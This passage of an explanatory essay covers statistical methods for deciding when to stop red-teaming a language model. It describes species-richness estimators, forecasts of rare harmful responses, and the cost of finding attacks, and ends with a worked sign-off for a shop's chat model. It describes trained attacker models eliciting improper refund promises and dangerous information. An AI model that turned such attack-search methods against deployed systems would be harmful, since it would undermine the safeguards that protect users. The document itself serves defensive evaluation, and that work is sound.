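The time since the last discovery is a poor stopping rule, because Böhme found that it could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. A tester who relied on it would have been more inclined to stop after 12 hours than after 24. The Good–Turing estimate gave more reason to stop at 24 hours, because new paths had become about nine times rarer by then.

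The Chao1 formula, which Böhme also uses, estimates the number of undiscovered kinds as the square of the number seen exactly once, divided by double the number seen exactly twice. If nine kinds in the example above appeared exactly twice, the estimate is 12²/(2 × 9) = 8 undiscovered kinds.

The other formula estimates the total number of kinds of attack from the overlap between two independent teams' findings. In the earlier case, one team found 20 kinds, the other found 15, and three were common to both. The second team therefore found 15% of the first team's 20. If its 15 kinds are also 15% of all the kinds that exist, there are 100 in total, and since the teams found 32 between them, they missed 68. If 14 kinds had been common to both, the estimated total would be about 21, which is the number the teams would have found. Teams that share tools or ideas overlap more, which makes the estimate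 too low.

The number of undiscovered kinds of defect is a poor measure of the risk to users. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. They apply the Good–Turing formula to reports from ordinary users to estimate the chance that a user will meet an unknown defect. When the reports come from a red team, the same formula estimates the chance that the team's next success will be of a new kind.

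They call the estimate an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. Mathematical guarantees for a single sample are loose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews one with a margin of at least 15 percentage points for 200 observations at 95% confidence, so the 6% estimate in the example is compatible with a true figure above 20%.

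The estimate can also fail completely if successes depend on one another. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) constructs a case in which an attacker uses each new kind of attack two, three or four times in a row, with equal probability, before moving on to another new kind. On average it uses each kind three times, so its next success is a new kind about a third of the time. But after 200 successes, at most two kinds have appeared only once, so the estimate is 1% or less. The developer can avoid this by running many separate searches and counting only one success from each.

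Feedback from earlier attempts causes a similar error. Most modern fuzzers adapt to such feedback, which raises the chance of finding a given bug as the search goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that this makes the standard estimates of residual risk systematically too low. An engineer who relied on them might have to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk. Estimates from an attacker model that is still learning have the same problem, so the developer should stop training it before collecting the successes she intends to count.

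Overestimating the remaining risk wastes testing time. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program in which one unusual run reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. The usual estimate counts each piece separately and jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen in no other run, and their estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. In tests on real programs, someone using the usual estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping. In red teaming, a conversation that combines five new tricks should likewise count once.

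The developer's estimate covers only attacks that this attacker could find. Böhme limits his claims to the fuzzer's search space, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits them further to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. The estimate also applies only to the model the attacker tested, so it no longer holds after the next patch.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test

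A test of a thousand prompts will probably miss a failure that affects one prompt in 100,000, but users of a popular model send such prompts every day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast these failures from near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure the probability of a bad response to each test prompt, which may be one in a million, then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

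Their method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the forecasts are:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance of a bad response to the worst prompt |
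|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. A model can also be risky when no single prompt is likely to produce a bad response. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the chance of at least one bad response is 63%.

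The tests used Claude models from 2024 and prompts that another model wrote to elicit dangerous information. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This is quick to compute from the model's internal probabilities, but it leaves out every other way to give the same information. A smaller test sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would get a bad response more than half the time.

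The forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who start using it in new ways. A developer can therefore use a forecast to spot a misleading clean test, but a low forecast doesn't mean the model is safe from someone who searches for bad prompts.

### The cost of the next attack

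When a developer is certain that attacks remain, it can measure how much work it takes to find one. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., Redwood Research, 2022) did this for a classifier meant to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Before adversarial training, contractors needed 13 minutes to find a failure with a software tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards they needed 26 and 44 minutes. The classifier was still easy to beat, so a pass-or-fail test would have hidden this improvement.

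The effort needed to find a failure depends on who is attacking and with what tools. Someone who tested the final classifier without the tool would have estimated that finding a failure takes 44 minutes, but anyone with the tool could find one in 26. In the 2025 competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people succeeded in all nine scenarios that a developer would have judged impractical to attack by counting only the search program's queries.

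An attack found for $500 proves that an attack costs at most $500, but no amount of testing proves that it costs at least that much, because someone else may know a cheaper way. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the more expensive of two attacker models wrote better prompts and improved faster with additional queries, but the cheaper one found a worse failure for the same money because it could make ten times as many queries. Across 223 combinations of budget and price, their forecasts were right about which attacker was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the same model. When the choice made a large difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

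One possible stopping rule is to end red teaming when finding another attack would cost more than the harm it would prevent. The developer needs to count the harm from everyone who might use the attack, not only from the person who finds it.

### A sign-off for an imaginary chat model

Suppose an online shop wants to release a chat model that answers customers' questions. The model must never promise a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow. The attack set is all text conversations of up to 20 messages. The shop expects 100,000 conversations a month. The developer first freezes the weights, system prompt, filters and sampling settings.

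She first replays 400 attacks from earlier rounds, 30 times each, and none succeeds. A few of them may still work occasionally.

She then has people read 3,000 random conversations, all in English, from a November trial with real customers. They find no improper promises. If the readers missed nothing, the rule of three puts the failure rate in such conversations at no more than 0.1%, which still allows 100 improper promises a month.

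She trains a new attacker from scratch against the frozen model, spending $60,000 and stopping only when the attacker's success rate has levelled off. She then freezes the attacker and runs 50,000 separate attempts at $2 each. People check the successes and confirm 200, or one in 250 attempts. Twelve kinds of attack appear only once among them, so the next success has about a 6% chance of being a new kind. The chance that a given attempt succeeds with a new kind of attack is 12/50,000, or about one in 4,200, so finding the next new kind should cost this attacker about $8,300.

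She also tests the attacker on planted flaws. It finds 19 of 20 in English and none of 10 in Spanish, so she has no evidence about Spanish and limits the release to English. Her tail forecast, which matches the table above, is that the worst of next month's 100,000 ordinary requests will have a 1.7% chance of producing an improper promise. She uses the forecast to decide how closely to monitor the model, but leaves it out of her claim because such forecasts are too low about a third of the time.

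The developer now has to decide what to do about the 200 successful attacks. If she patches them, she has a new model and must repeat the tests. If she releases the model as it is, a customer with the same attacker would spend about $500 per success, not counting the training. With an average refund of $40, that isn't worthwhile for a single refund, but it pays off once 13 people use the same attack. She decides that the shop can afford the risk if staff approve every refund before any money moves. The evidence permits this sentence:

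> In English text conversations like those in our November trial, this version makes an improper refund promise less than once in 1,000 conversations (95% confidence). It resisted each of 400 earlier attacks 30 times in a row. An attacker we trained against it for $60,000 succeeded in one of every 250 attempts.

She can't write that an attack costs at least $500, because a better attacker might need less. If the new attacker had failed in all 50,000 attempts, she could say so in the last part and add that its success rate is probably below 0.006%, but she still couldn't write that no attack exists.
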